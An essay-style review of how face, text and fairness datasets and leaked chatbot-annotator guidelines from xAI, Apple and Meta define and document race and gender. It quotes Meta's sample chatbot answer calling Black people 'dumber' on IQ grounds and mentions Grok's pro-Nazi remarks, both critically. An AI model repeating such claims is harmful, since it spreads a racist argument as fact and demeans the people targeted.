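MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft researchers released in 2016, is a better example because its makers took great care over another label, the celebrity's identity. It contained about 10 million images of 100,000 people. To build a test set, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (*MS-Celeb-1M*, 2016) worked for hundreds of hours to check by hand whether some 30,000 photographs showed the right celebrity. At least two of the researchers judged each photograph, often after reading the page it came from, and they discussed any disagreement.

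The paper has one sentence on race: "We cover all the major races in the world (Caucasian, Mongoloid, and Negroid)." These terms come from the scientific racism of earlier centuries. Guo and colleagues plot the celebrities' professions, nationalities, ages and genders, but give no figures for race and say that the dataset's size guarantees its diversity. This was the only one of the 92 databases described in such terms, so it should not be taken as typical of the field. No one labeled individual images with these terms, and the damage to the data was probably small. But the sentence shows that experienced researchers could publish a three-race theory of humanity in 2016 without citing a source.

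Microsoft took the dataset down in 2019, after a *Financial Times* investigation, and said only that the research challenge was over. Copies still circulate. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, other teams have built new fairness datasets from it, including RFW. Another team inferred celebrities' nationality from their biographies and used it to assign a race-related label to 20,000 images.

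### How far to trust the count

Dataset makers who published nothing about labelling may still have given annotators thorough instructions. PubFig's workers, for example, could have had a page of unpublished guidance on race. Scheuerman and colleagues concede that they sometimes had to "read between the lines", and they suggest interviewing the makers. Their figures are good evidence of what a user of these databases could find out, but much weaker evidence of what annotators knew.

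The sample is also limited because it ends in 2019, leaves out companies' private data, and gives obscure and famous databases equal weight.

Three of the authors coded the documentation and discussed their decisions regularly, and the lead author checked the results. They report no agreement score, so readers cannot tell how often the codebook left room for doubt. Some decisions look debatable. The team quote the makers of 10K US Adult Faces explaining that twelve workers labelled each face for gender as well as race, but do not appear to count this as explaining the gender labels. They also mention an Indian film database whose makers took gender from IMDb. Counting both would raise the gender figure from 4 to 6 of 33, while leaving out MORPH would lower the race figure from 6 to 5 of 15. Neither change affects the main finding, that most makers explained nothing. The team published their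 spreadsheet, so anyone can recode it.

They also describe their own positions, which most of the dataset makers did not. All four work in the United States, one is Black and three are White, and they write that their theories of race and gender are largely Western. Many families in the Netherlands have Moroccan roots, so someone with a different background might have asked why "Moroccan" made sense as an option in a database made there before treating it as odd.

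### ImageNet's people

The audit covered databases that face researchers used. Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* (2019) examined ImageNet, a general collection of more than 14 million images that was central to the rise of modern AI. ImageNet's makers wanted to map the whole world of objects. They took their categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English that Princeton University began in the 1980s. They then collected matching pictures from the internet and paid Mechanical Turk workers to sort them.

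ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, including nouns for people. Crawford and Paglen counted 2,833 categories under "person". Some were jobs, and others were races and nationalities, such as "Black Woman", "Alaska Native" and "Uzbek". Many were insults, including racist slurs and words such as "Jezebel" and "spinster". "Hermaphrodite" came under "bisexual", which came under "sensualist". ImageNet, which dates from 2009, also had a category for "Mulatto", a term the US census dropped in 1930.

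ImageNet's labels did have a public source, WordNet, which records how English speakers use words. A dictionary needs entries for insults so that readers can understand them, but when workers attach an insult to a stranger's holiday photograph, it becomes a claim about that person. Many of the labels also name things that no photograph can show. For example, ImageNet had separate categories for assistant and associate professors. Citing WordNet would have satisfied the 2020 codebook, but it would not have told workers when, if ever, to apply a word.

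The essay is a critical reading with striking examples, but Crawford and Paglen did not sample images to measure how many had bad labels. Most researchers knew ImageNet through its annual competition, which left out the "person" categories. Crawford and Paglen had to train their own program, ImageNet Roulette, to show what those labels could do. It labelled photographs that visitors uploaded. The program demonstrated a risk but is not evidence that any product on sale behaved that way.

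The makers began responding before the essay appeared. In January 2019, 1.2 million pictures of people became unavailable on Stanford University's servers, with a notice that the site was under maintenance. The list of "person" categories stayed online for a time, and people could still download the addresses of the original images. Crawford and Paglen have mixed feelings about such removals. They protect the people pictured, but programs trained on the old data remain in use, and outsiders can no longer examine what those programs learned from.

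The essay also criticises UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 faces with the race labels "White", "Black", "Asian", "Indian" and "Others", and compares this list to apartheid's four categories. The lists are similar, but this proves little because the essay doesn't show that the dataset's makers drew on South African law. A simpler objection is that users can't tell from the label "Others" whom it includes.

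### Datasets and audits from 2025 and 2026

UTKFace is still in use. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) compares five popular face datasets and ranks UTKFace among the two most inclusive. It measures how evenly each dataset covers ages, races and genders, but not how the dataset's makers defined those categories. It then combines UTKFace with other collections into a more balanced dataset, which leaves out the "other" gender for lack of data. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) likewise estimates the race, age and gender of every face detected in a sample of 79,902 web images. Such audits can reveal that a group is missing only if their categories include that group.

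Recent researchers tend to describe their procedures more fully. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, a team classified people in nearly 200 million image regions by perceived race or ethnicity. They combined the categories of three earlier datasets into seven and searched captions for related countries and terms. Three AI models then labelled 7 million of the resulting images, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed, the same rule PubFig applied to labels from human workers. A classifier trained on a selection of these images labelled the rest.

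To check the classifier, two people labelled 648 of the images. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.654, and their average agreement with the classifier was nearly the same, at 0.638. The two people disagreed most over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. The US government rearranged the first of these groups of categories in 2024.

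The team admit that their scheme mixes race with ethnicity and call this "inherently inconsistent", but keep it to match earlier work. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare results, but it also shows how a scheme can persist after its users have stopped believing in it. They cite other datasets as the source of the categories, so a reader who wants to know why "Hispanic" is on the list would have to trace where those datasets got it.

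High agreement is easier to get with artificial faces. In the AI-generated pain-detection dataset by Taati and colleagues, the kappa for race was 0.92, nearly as high as for gender.

Older labelling practices continue alongside better ones. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) tests software that estimates where people are looking. Neither of its two datasets had demographic labels, so the researchers ran a face classifier over them and had one person correct its apparent mistakes. The options were "Caucasian", "Asian" and "Afro-American", plus "Unsure" if that person could not decide. The description of these steps is clear, but it doesn't define the three groups, and it is unclear which label someone from India or Mexico would get.

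Other researchers now state openly that they are labelling appearances. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) states that race and gender are socially constructed, and that a computer-generated person cannot have a self-identified race. It therefore measures which group of real, self-identified people a generated face most resembles. In *Fairness is in the details* (2025), three non-experts decide gender by majority vote, and the paper acknowledges that two options exclude transgender and bigender people. *UFPR-PEs*, the Brazilian benchmark built on politicians' declarations, comes with a warning that its race labels are administrative and not biological.

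None of these papers repeats the 2020 count, so it is unknown whether the proportion has risen from 3 in 15. The papers are few, and their authors were already thinking about demographic labels, so they are probably among the most careful in the field. It has become common for these papers to describe how the labelling was done and to acknowledge that a label is only "perceived". They still rarely explain where the categories came from, and when they do, they usually trace them to an earlier dataset.

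In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) come to a similar view of the wider field. They compared 27 image datasets that researchers had used to test for fairness. Most contained pictures taken from the internet, seven had since been withdrawn, and only four came with any mention of the subjects' consent. People in such datasets seldom describe themselves, so researchers have to guess their race and gender from the picture. Scheuerman worked on both this comparison and the 2020 audit, so the two are not independent. The comparison also serves to introduce the team's own dataset.

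That dataset, which Sony AI released in 2025, departs most clearly from the old pattern. Its 1,981 subjects reported their own pronouns and ancestry. Xiang and colleagues chose pronouns because they are less private than gender identity, and ancestry because its regions are more stable than any one country's racial categories. An Egyptian American can choose "Northern Africa", and nobody has to decide whether that person is White. But an American auditor may not be able to work out a subject's race from their ancestry. A Black family that has lived in Georgia for two centuries could reasonably choose Africa, the Americas or both.

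The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* also shows a problem with replacing race with skin colour. Skin tone may be a more physical trait than race, but a label for it still depends on who is looking. Subjects picked their apparent skin tone in each photograph from six shades. When Sony's own experts labelled a sample of the same pictures, their agreement with the data from the two supplying companies was only 0.53 and 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. For facial hairstyle, it was about 0.95.

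## What text datasets and fairness research say about theirs

Annotators can also work with race and gender in text. The makers of a hate speech dataset have to decide which groups a post can be hateful towards, and whose judgement to rely on. Several teams have read the documentation of text datasets, much as Scheuerman and colleagues did for 92 face databases. Others have read papers in which researchers sort people by race and gender to test software for bias.

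### Who labelled the hate speech

*Web(er) of Hate* covers 135 datasets in 36 languages, drawn from a public catalogue and a search for newer papers. For 78 of them (58%), the makers published nothing about who the annotators were. Only 16 (12%) came with information about the annotators' race or ethnicity.

Race is almost absent in the neighbouring field of argument quality assessment. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, reviewed 103 datasets of arguments rated for qualities such as clarity or persuasiveness. Eighteen took their labels automatically from websites, so the figures below cover the other 85.

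| What the makers published about annotators | Hate speech (135 datasets) | Argument quality (85 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78 | 45 |
| Age | 33 | 18 |
| Gender | 33 | 11 |
| Race or ethnicity | 16 | 2 at most |

Some of these omissions have reasonable explanations. Eighty of the hate speech datasets are wholly or partly in languages other than English, and American racial categories may mean little to their annotators. A team of three annotators may also prefer not to publish details that would identify its members.

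Missing information about annotators matters more when their individual answers are missing too. Majority voting settled the labels in 48 of the hate speech datasets. Nine datasets excluded posts on which annotators disagreed, a rule that would have removed the lesbian's post about the march. Teams met to discuss disagreements for only eight datasets. A user who has one label per post and no information about the annotators can't check whether the outvoted annotators belonged to the group the post was about.

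### Which groups a post can be hateful towards

Of the 135 hate speech datasets in the survey, 23 had no published definition of what was being labelled, 71 used a definition from earlier work, and 41 had a new one. 60% of the published definitions named a basis for hate, such as race or gender. These cover about half of all the datasets, so for the other half a reader can't learn from a definition which groups count. Fewer definitions divided hate into types, such as racism and sexism, or referred to the speaker's intent. One of these figures is 36% and the other is 47%, but the survey's text and its appendix disagree about which is which.

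Borrowing a definition makes datasets easier to compare, but it also carries over the judgements of whoever wrote it, which can go out of date. *Web(er) of Hate* points out that Meta and X have changed their policies on hate speech against transgender people. Guidelines based on either company's rules therefore need a date, just as a "White" column in American data does.

The category scheme can cause problems even when the definition is clear. In 24 datasets, annotators had to pick one label from a list of three or more. If the options are "racist", "sexist" and "neither", annotators must label a post that demeans Black women in particular as either racist or sexist, and a filter trained on that label will learn only half of what was wrong with the post.

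These figures describe what the makers wrote in their papers, which may differ from what they told annotators. In *Resources for Automated Identification of Online Gender-Based Violence*, Abercrombie, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined 63 datasets covering sexism, misogyny or other gender-based abuse. Of these, 28 were meant to label "sexism" and 16 to label "misogyny", often with little explanation of either word. One described sexism simply as "hate against women".

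Abercrombie and colleagues distinguish sexism from misogyny, following the philosopher Kate Manne. In her account, sexism is the set of beliefs that justifies men's higher position, and misogyny is the behaviour that enforces it. On this view, a post claiming that women are too emotional to be judges is sexist, while a threat against a woman for becoming a judge is misogynistic. An annotator who knows only "hate against women" would probably mark the threat but might not mark the post, because its tone is calm and its author may think of it as a compliment to women's warmth.

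In an Austrian dataset of news comments, the two words were deliberately treated as one. The guidelines were presented as help for annotators in deciding, not as an accurate definition. This seems fair if a newspaper wants to remove both kinds of comment, and other users can see that they shouldn't read more into the label. For another dataset, Samory and colleagues went much further and built a codebook for sexism from nearly 30 psychological questionnaires, one from 1972. Readers can look up where each idea came from and decide whether it still applies.

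Datasets also differ in whom they count as a target. Several list only "women". One has separate options for women, men, non-binary people, transgender women, transgender men and transgender people in general. Its makers took the list from the groups that American law protects.

Full information about annotators was available for only nine of the 63 datasets, and individual labels for six. The makers of only one dataset reported whether their annotators had suffered online abuse. Abercrombie and colleagues, who work with charities that oppose violence against women, want dataset makers to adopt the framework of "gender-based violence" used by the United Nations and other public bodies, but they found no dataset that did. This is a flaw in the datasets only if that framework is right, but the thin definitions would be a problem under any framework.

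### Two wider reviews

*The Consensus Trap* reviews 346 papers. Its team started with 30,897 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences and kept those in which annotation was a substantial topic. Three researchers read these, grouped papers that dealt with similar problems and wrote up the themes, a method called reflexive thematic synthesis. They did not collect the papers' annotation guidelines or count how many explained a category, as an audit would.

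One theme in the review is that category schemes often "favor mathematical tractability over sociological accuracy", so annotators must describe people with two genders or a few broad races. The review cites six works for this and gives no figure for how often it happens. A paper could also pass the initial keyword filter just by using a term such as "positionality" or "epistemic justice", which critics of annotation use more than other researchers do. The review is good evidence that critics in several fields have described the same problem, but weak evidence of how common it is.

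One of the works it cites, Mayeda and colleagues' *Applying Data Feminism Principles to Assess Bias in English and Arabic NLP* (2025), scores a random sample of papers on how they presented their datasets. The papers come from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. The codebook for the scores is based on data feminism, an approach Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein proposed in 2020. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) summarises the seven principles of data feminism, which include examining who holds power, questioning binary categories, paying attention to context and giving credit for the labour behind data. On scales from 1 to 5, the sampled papers averaged close to 1, though a small group scored very high.

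The random sample is valuable because most other audits cover only research on bias or abuse, whose authors already have a reason to think about race and gender. But papers can score low for many reasons, and one about splitting Arabic words into their parts might earn a 1 on several principles without containing any race or gender labels. The scores suggest that NLP researchers seldom discuss the social side of their data, but they don't measure how many of those who used racial or gender categories explained them.

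### Race in fairness research

Hanna and colleagues wrote that fairness research often adopted racial categories with little attention to their histories, even though the field sorts people by race in order to find discrimination. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) took up a related question and counted how often researchers gave any reason for the categories they used. They examined 60 papers that mentioned race, all from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of a leading conference on fairness in computing.

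Twenty-four of the papers mentioned or discussed race but did not sort anyone by it. Another 12 used only abstract groups, leaving whoever applied the method to fill them in. The remaining 24 used specific categories, in 14 different schemes. The most common scheme, used in 11 papers, compared Black people with White people. Other papers compared White people with everyone else, or Black people with everyone else, and two used skin tone. Eight used more than two racial categories.

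None of the papers used exactly the US census categories. This seems to contradict Smart and colleagues' claim that annotation usually relies on state categories, but the conflict may be small. If a researcher keeps only "Black" and "White" from court records with seven racial options, the labels no longer match the census but still come from a government form. One team kept race and ethnicity in a single column because the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office had recorded them that way.

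Only nine of the 24 papers that used specific racial categories gave any reason for choosing them. Abdu and colleagues also report a lower share, 13 of all 60 papers, but many of those 60 had no list of races to justify. The reasons were often practical, such as using whatever categories the data came with or having an algorithm that could handle only two groups.

Others cited earlier work, and a label's meaning could change from one paper to the next. A 2020 paper cited *Gender Shades* as a precedent for substituting skin colour for race, although Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen skin type because they distrusted racial labels.

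Researchers can give a good reason for their categories in a couple of sentences. One team that classified Twitter users by race and gender wrote that both are socially constructed, that other schemes were possible, and that theirs was a simplified picture of divisions in the United States. The team thus told readers which society the categories belong to and warned against using them elsewhere.

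Only three of the 24 papers explained how they treated multiracial people. One used a "mixed" label, one put them under "other", and one left them out. In a comparison of Black and White defendants, someone with one Black and one White parent could count in either group, in both or in neither. Readers of the other 21 papers can't tell how such a person was counted, or whether the people who collected the data had already decided.

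One person did all the coding for this study, and the sample ends in 2020. Abdu and colleagues note that the conference has since become more self-critical, so newer papers may do better.

### Old labels in popular datasets

Fairness researchers often inherit their categories because they reuse the same few datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* identified 226 datasets in 558 articles published between 2014 and mid-2021. More than 100 of them appeared only once, while 118 articles used Adult, 81 used COMPAS and 35 used German Credit, a set of loan records.

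Adult consists of answers to a US government survey from March 1994, and about a fifth of the articles used it. The survey predates the 1997 standards and recorded a single race for each multiracial person, so researchers who use Adult may have nothing to report about multiracial people. They could still tell readers that the categories date from 1994.

The survey calls the field's general problem "documentation debt" and attributes it to opacity, where a dataset is poorly documented, and sparsity, where the information exists but does not reach the people who need it. German Credit is an example of sparsity. Researchers had long used it to test whether lending software treats men and women equally, but a 2019 report showed that the data do not reliably record a borrower's sex. The survey lists eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that still used sex as the protected characteristic. Their results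 may show that a method runs correctly, but they are poor evidence of how it would treat women.

Better documentation would have helped those eight teams only if they had read it. The same may be true of notes on where racial categories come from, especially when a dataset is distributed as a ready-made file and its history is in a separate report.

### Gender in research on biased language

Much of the research on gender bias in language software involves no annotated people. In a typical test, researchers check whether a program associates "doctor" more closely with "he" than with "she", and treat the pronouns as representing men and women. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research*, read 176 papers on the subject to find out what their authors meant by gender. The usual stand-ins for gender were pronouns, lists of gendered words and first names.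 Only 18 relied on gender labels from annotators.

Devinney and colleagues read the papers in two rounds. The first had 126 papers from existing bibliographies, and the second had 50 chosen at random from a search of work published in 2020 and 2021. Gender was not defined in 55% of the papers in the first round and 52% in the second. For most of these, they could work out a definition from the methods, but for nine papers they could not. Many authors who left gender undefined had defined "bias" clearly.

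The share of papers that considered only men and women fell from 94% to 82%. This may reflect a real change, though the two rounds used different methods to find papers. Nine papers in the second round allowed for more genders in theory, but more than half of them had trouble doing so in practice, for example because they had few non-binary participants.

Some authors explained why they used only two genders. One pair wrote that they did so "to be compatible with existing datasets" and that they were not rejecting non-binary gender. Another team said it was following the literature. Matching earlier work keeps results comparable but also prolongs the use of a doubtful scheme, as with the racial categories for LAION-400M.

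In judging the papers, Devinney and colleagues favour Judith Butler's theory that gender is something people do through repeated acts, and they regard a two-gender model as inaccurate. Readers who disagree can still accept the finding that half the papers did not define gender. Two categories may be enough for a study of how software handles "he" and "she", as long as the researchers present the results as findings about pronouns. But many of the papers treated grammatical gender, pronouns and people's own gender as the same thing.

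### Text and faces compared

About 83% of the hate speech datasets came with a definition of hate, but a definition that forbids attacks based on "race, gender or religion" doesn't explain what any of those words covers. The figure therefore doesn't show that text datasets are better documented than face datasets, even though only three of the 15 face databases with race labels had a source for their racial categories. Hate is what the makers of the text datasets set out to label, so the closer equivalent in a face database is the celebrity's identity or the camera angle, which makers also tended to describe well.

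Race labels in fairness papers are a closer comparison. Nine of 24 fairness papers gave a reason for their race categories, while three of 15 face databases gave a source for theirs. Both samples are small, and Abdu and colleagues counted almost any reason, so these figures don't show that either field is better at justifying its categories.

Text research has a clear advantage in that it depends less often on a stranger's guess based on somebody's appearance. No more than seven of the 176 papers on gender bias took gender from profile photographs. Text research also provides more information about annotators, since the makers of 57 hate speech datasets published at least something about them. The audit of face databases did not record whether their makers did the same, so the size of the difference is unknown.

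Makers of face databases explained lighting more carefully than race, and fairness researchers do something similar. Abdu and colleagues observe that these researchers often state exactly which mathematical definition of fairness they use but rarely say how they defined the groups they compare.

### What a gap in the documentation can show

Some makers of text datasets had annotation guidelines that they had not published. Romberg and colleagues at first found guidelines for only 32 of their 103 datasets. After they wrote to the makers, guidelines for 14 more became public. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* received corrections and comments from 79 people who had made or knew the datasets, which suggests that people still remember or have on file much of what the papers leave out.

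As with the face databases, missing documentation therefore reveals little about what annotators knew, but some gaps are more informative than others. If a paper reports error rates for Black and White people, somebody must have decided how to classify everyone in the data, including any multiracial people, even if the paper never mentions them. A missing account of a category's history is harder to interpret, because the dataset's makers may never have considered it.

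None of these audits counted how often guidelines explained a category's social history. Abercrombie and colleagues looked for social theory, Abdu and colleagues for reasons, and Devinney and colleagues for definitions. A dataset could do well on all three even if its annotators didn't know that some lesbians have reclaimed "dyke", or badly even if its makers had spent a day explaining such things to annotators in person. Researchers would have to read the instructions to find out which is more common.

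## What leaked company instructions tell annotators about race and gender

Companies that build chatbots rarely publish the instructions they give annotators, so most of the direct evidence comes from documents that journalists have obtained. The annotators in these reports mainly judge a chatbot's answers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI's contractors read a user's request, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible answers. The company uses their ratings to improve ChatGPT, so an instruction about what makes a good answer on race could affect what many people read.

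Two of the leaks directly address how annotators should treat racism as a subject. One came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the other from an Apple contractor.

### xAI's guidance on "woke ideology"

Musk founded xAI in 2023 after complaining that other chatbots were too "woke", a disparaging word for progressive views on matters such as race and gender. In February 2025 Business Insider reported on internal documents for the company's "AI tutors", who rate answers from its chatbot, Grok. xAI told the tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* recounts that Grok was not to "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", but was also not to claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. To apply both rules, a tutor has to know which debates have only one reasonable side, which xAI's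 worked examples were presumably meant to teach.

In one example about racism against White people, xAI marked an answer as a violation. The answer had added that racism is often systemic, meaning that it can lie in laws and institutions as well as in individual attitudes. According to *Grok AI*, in the personal newsletter theprattperspective, xAI wanted "a hard yes". xAI praised another answer for giving historical context on the one-drop rule, which the US census once used to decide who was Black.

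The two verdicts can be partly reconciled. The one-drop rule is part of history, so explaining it well requires some history. Whether people can be racist towards White people is a yes-or-no question, so a remark about institutions may look like dodging the "yes". But the answer depends on what "racism" means. If it means racial prejudice, the answer is plainly yes. Some scholars and activists reserve the word for prejudice backed by institutional power, and many of them would say no. "A hard yes" relies on the first definition, and a tutor could apply it for months without learning that there is another.

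The examples are also hard to extend to new cases. Suppose a user asks why Black families in the United States have less wealth on average than White families, and Grok mentions the decades in which lenders and federal agencies refused mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. That answer is both historical context, which xAI praised, and a claim that racism is systemic, which it penalised. In these two examples, xAI accepted history as an account of the past but not as a qualification to a statement about the present. A tutor rating the mortgage answer would probably end up guessing what xAI wanted.

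The newsletter also reports that xAI listed racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism as "social phobias", which Grok should avoid unless a user brought them up. This rule makes sense when a user asks for a recipe, but it is less helpful for the question about wealth, where racism is relevant even though the user hasn't mentioned it.

Rumage's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* reports that reviewers were also told to challenge Grok's answers on feminism. They flagged an answer that said a diversity quota at Disney could support "meaningful representation". That decision is easier to defend than the one about systemic racism, because whether a quota does any good is a matter of opinion, and the answer favoured one side.

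One worker thought xAI was training "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". But a company spokesperson told Fox News that a later model, Grok 4.20, was "the only non-woke AI in existence" and gave "unfiltered, evidence-based answers".

It is unclear how much the tutors' guidance changed Grok. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) summarises tests in which The New York Times repeatedly gave Grok questions from a survey of political ideology. By July 2025, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. xAI had warned its tutors about "woke" answers on several subjects, including discrimination, so the guidance evidently did not determine Grok's answers.

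The test covered all of xAI's updates, including changes to the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. Snoswell thinks the system prompt was probably a key factor in the pro-Nazi remarks Grok made that July, so those remarks are poor evidence of what the tutors' guidelines did.

### Apple's 2024 and 2025 guidelines

In September 2025 Politico reported on guidelines used at TransPerfect, a translation and data company with about 200 people in Barcelona working on Apple's AI models. Politico compared a version used from 2024 to early 2025 with one Apple issued in March 2025. The table combines details from 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense* and AppleInsider's *Apple’s AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy*.

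| Subject | Earlier version | March 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerance | Harmful, with a definition | Passage removed |
| Systemic racism | Included | Removed |
| Discrimination | Harmful | Still harmful |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) policies | Not on the list of sensitive topics | On the list |
| A question calling Trump supporters "radical" | Possibly political discrimination | Possibly inflammatory, and a stereotype |

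Apple also added elections, vaccines, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan to the list of sensitive topics, which already included LGBTQ+ rights and gun control. According to AppleInsider, annotators are told to pay close attention to topics marked as sensitive and to expect more consideration, context and evidence in the answers. If so, Apple may have been asking for more background on diversity policies even as it removed some of that background from the guidelines.

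How much it removed on systemic racism is uncertain, because 9to5Mac describes a section on the subject, AppleInsider and MobileSyrup describe only a mention, and none of them quotes the wording. The difference matters because a passing mention would have helped only annotators who already knew how racism works, while a section could have taught the others something about it.

Apple called claims that it had changed its approach "completely false", as did Phil Shawe, co-chief executive of TransPerfect. Apple said that it trains its own models, that outside companies help evaluate them on a range of topics, and that it updates those topics regularly. Shawe said TransPerfect had received more than 70 updates over the past year and that none had changed any policy. Neither company denied the particular edits, and Politico pointed out that Shawe did not specify which claims were false.

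Seventy updates a year is more than one a week. Comparing two versions can show that a passage disappeared, but not when it was removed, what reason Apple gave, or whether annotators received similar advice in another document. The frequency of updates makes a routine explanation for the removal more plausible, but a politically motivated edit could easily be one of the 70.

The timing fits either account. President Trump returned to office in January 2025. In late February, shortly before the new guidelines, Apple's shareholders voted in favour of its diversity initiatives and Trump publicly pressed the company to scrap them (Nolan, 2025, *Trump puts pressure on Apple to scrap DEI efforts*). Apple was defending its programmes, although its chief executive, Tim Cook, had said that they might have to change to comply with the law. Apple therefore had a motive to avoid trouble over DEI, but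 these accounts don't show that it made the edit for that reason.

### Is social context neutral?

Critics of the new guidelines believe that Apple removed useful context for political reasons. MobileSyrup says the changes were probably a response to Trump's campaign against DEI. Losing that context could affect ratings. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot how to find reliable tenants, and it suggests rejecting applicants from certain postcodes. An annotator who knows how segregated many American cities are would see that this could exclude mostly Black applicants, but one who knows only that discrimination is harmful may miss the problem because the advice doesn't insult anyone or mention race.

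AppleInsider, by contrast, describes the change as a routine update that kept the list of topics current. Wynne, in *Regarding Apple’s AI guidelines shift*, calls the change a correction, arguing that reasonable people disagree about DEI and that AI systems should not treat one political view as obviously right.

The old definition of intolerance, "characterized by a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality", gives the defenders some support. Under it, an annotator could reasonably have marked a polite argument against racial quotas in hiring as harmful. If Apple wanted its models to be able to present that argument, it had good reason to change the wording. It could also have kept an explanation of how discrimination works without making enthusiasm for diversity part of the test.

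Much of the dispute comes from treating several claims as one. American law once restricted citizenship by race, which is a matter of record. Social scientists disagree about how much of today's racial inequality comes from such laws and from present institutions. Whether an employer should have a diversity programme is a political question. A company could state the legal history in its guidelines, tell annotators that social scientists disagree about its present effects, and take no side on diversity programmes. Wynne's argument is strong when applied to DEI policies, but it gives no reason to leave out the history.

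Snoswell argues that every AI system has biases, so companies should be open about whose values they build in. This is persuasive for many judgements about what a chatbot ought to say. But some kinds of context are easier to check than others, and an annotator can look up the date of a law without sharing the politics of whoever mentioned it.

A July 2025 executive order bars US federal agencies from buying AI models that are not "ideologically neutral". According to Bellan (2025), in *USA*, the order's description of DEI includes critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. Trump said the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality" (Michigan Public, 2025). The order came four months after Apple's March guidelines, so it can't have prompted them. But it gives any company that sells to the government a commercial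 reason to keep the phrase "systemic racism" out of its instructions, whether or not annotators need the idea. Bellan also reports experts' warnings that the order could have a chilling effect on developers.

### Meta's example on race and intelligence

A third leak shows that an answer can leave out social context and still be far from neutral. In August 2025 Reuters reported on Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages on what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train chatbots. Global News carried the story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as race, so a chatbot could "write a paragraph arguing that black people are dumber than white people."

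Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* quotes the sample answer that Meta marked acceptable. The answer said that Black people are "dumber", cited a difference in average IQ scores between Black and White Americans, and added, "That's a fact." A difference in average scores doesn't show what caused it, and it doesn't justify the insult. Researchers have argued for decades over the effects of schooling, poverty and the design of the tests, and earlier generations used test scores to defend racial hierarchies. An annotator who learned from this example would have accepted an old racist argument as fact.

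Meta did not allow answers that dehumanised people, for instance by calling them "brainless monkeys". An annotator could follow this rule without knowing how long racists have compared Black people to apes, so a short rule may be enough for cruder insults. But the IQ answer looks like ordinary science, and an annotator would need to know more to see what is wrong with it.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, which also said that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but told Engadget that the examples in question were erroneous notes, inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them. Reuters reported that Meta had not revised some of the other passages Reuters asked about and had no comment on the race example, so it is unclear whether Meta had removed that example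 when Reuters published.

### How much of the industry the leaks cover

The xAI and Apple documents are a tiny part of what annotators receive. Separately, Business Insider found 85 documents, thousands of pages in all, that a single contractor, Scale AI, had left open to anyone with the link. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, they included at least seven confidential manuals for Google and described at least ten xAI projects.

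Leaks are also a skewed sample, because people tend to leak what troubles them and journalists quote what will interest readers. A manual that explained the history of a slur would probably never make the news. The xAI and Apple cases both concern chatbot answers during a heated period in American politics, so they are weak evidence about instructions for labelling faces or hate speech, or about work for companies in other countries.

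Other leaks suggest that guidelines vary widely. One, which the magazine Inc. obtained from the data company Surge AI, was last updated in July 2024. Futurism reports that chatbots were to refuse to write an essay about gay people pushing a "gay agenda" but could tell a joke about gay people if it was not insulting and put nobody at risk of harm. The guidelines called gay people a "protected characteristic", a legal term that signals a need for care but doesn't explain which jokes gay people have reason to find insulting. An annotator in Kenya or the Philippines may know different jokes and stereotypes. Surge AI said the document was several years old and only for internal research.

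In the guides that Cox described in September 2026, OpenAI asked for accurate, clear and "appropriately warm" answers. Cox reports nothing in them about race or gender, though a news story about privacy might well leave that out. Later that month, leaked Microsoft documents showed contractors choosing which of two AI-generated images better matched a user's request. Many requests were for sexualised pictures of women, according to The A.V. Club's *Microsoft contracts humans to review Copilot’s creepiest images*. If contractors judge only how well an image matches the request, an image that demeans a woman can get a high rating.

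Companies have occasionally published such rules themselves. In 2017 Google told its search raters to flag racial slurs and content that promotes hatred on grounds such as race, according to Fortune (2017). Taken literally, that would include slurs that members of the group had reclaimed. *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) reports that OpenAI published guidelines in 2023 saying that ChatGPT, if asked about a subject like racism, should describe other people's views and not "judge one group as good or bad". Reviewers would still have had to decide whose views to include.

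The software developer Willison (2025) calls documents like Meta's some of the best documentation of how AI systems should behave, but finds it understandable that Meta kept its own confidential. AppleInsider reports that even the annotators in Barcelona were not supposed to know that their client was Apple, which would have made it hard for them to ask the company why a definition had been removed.

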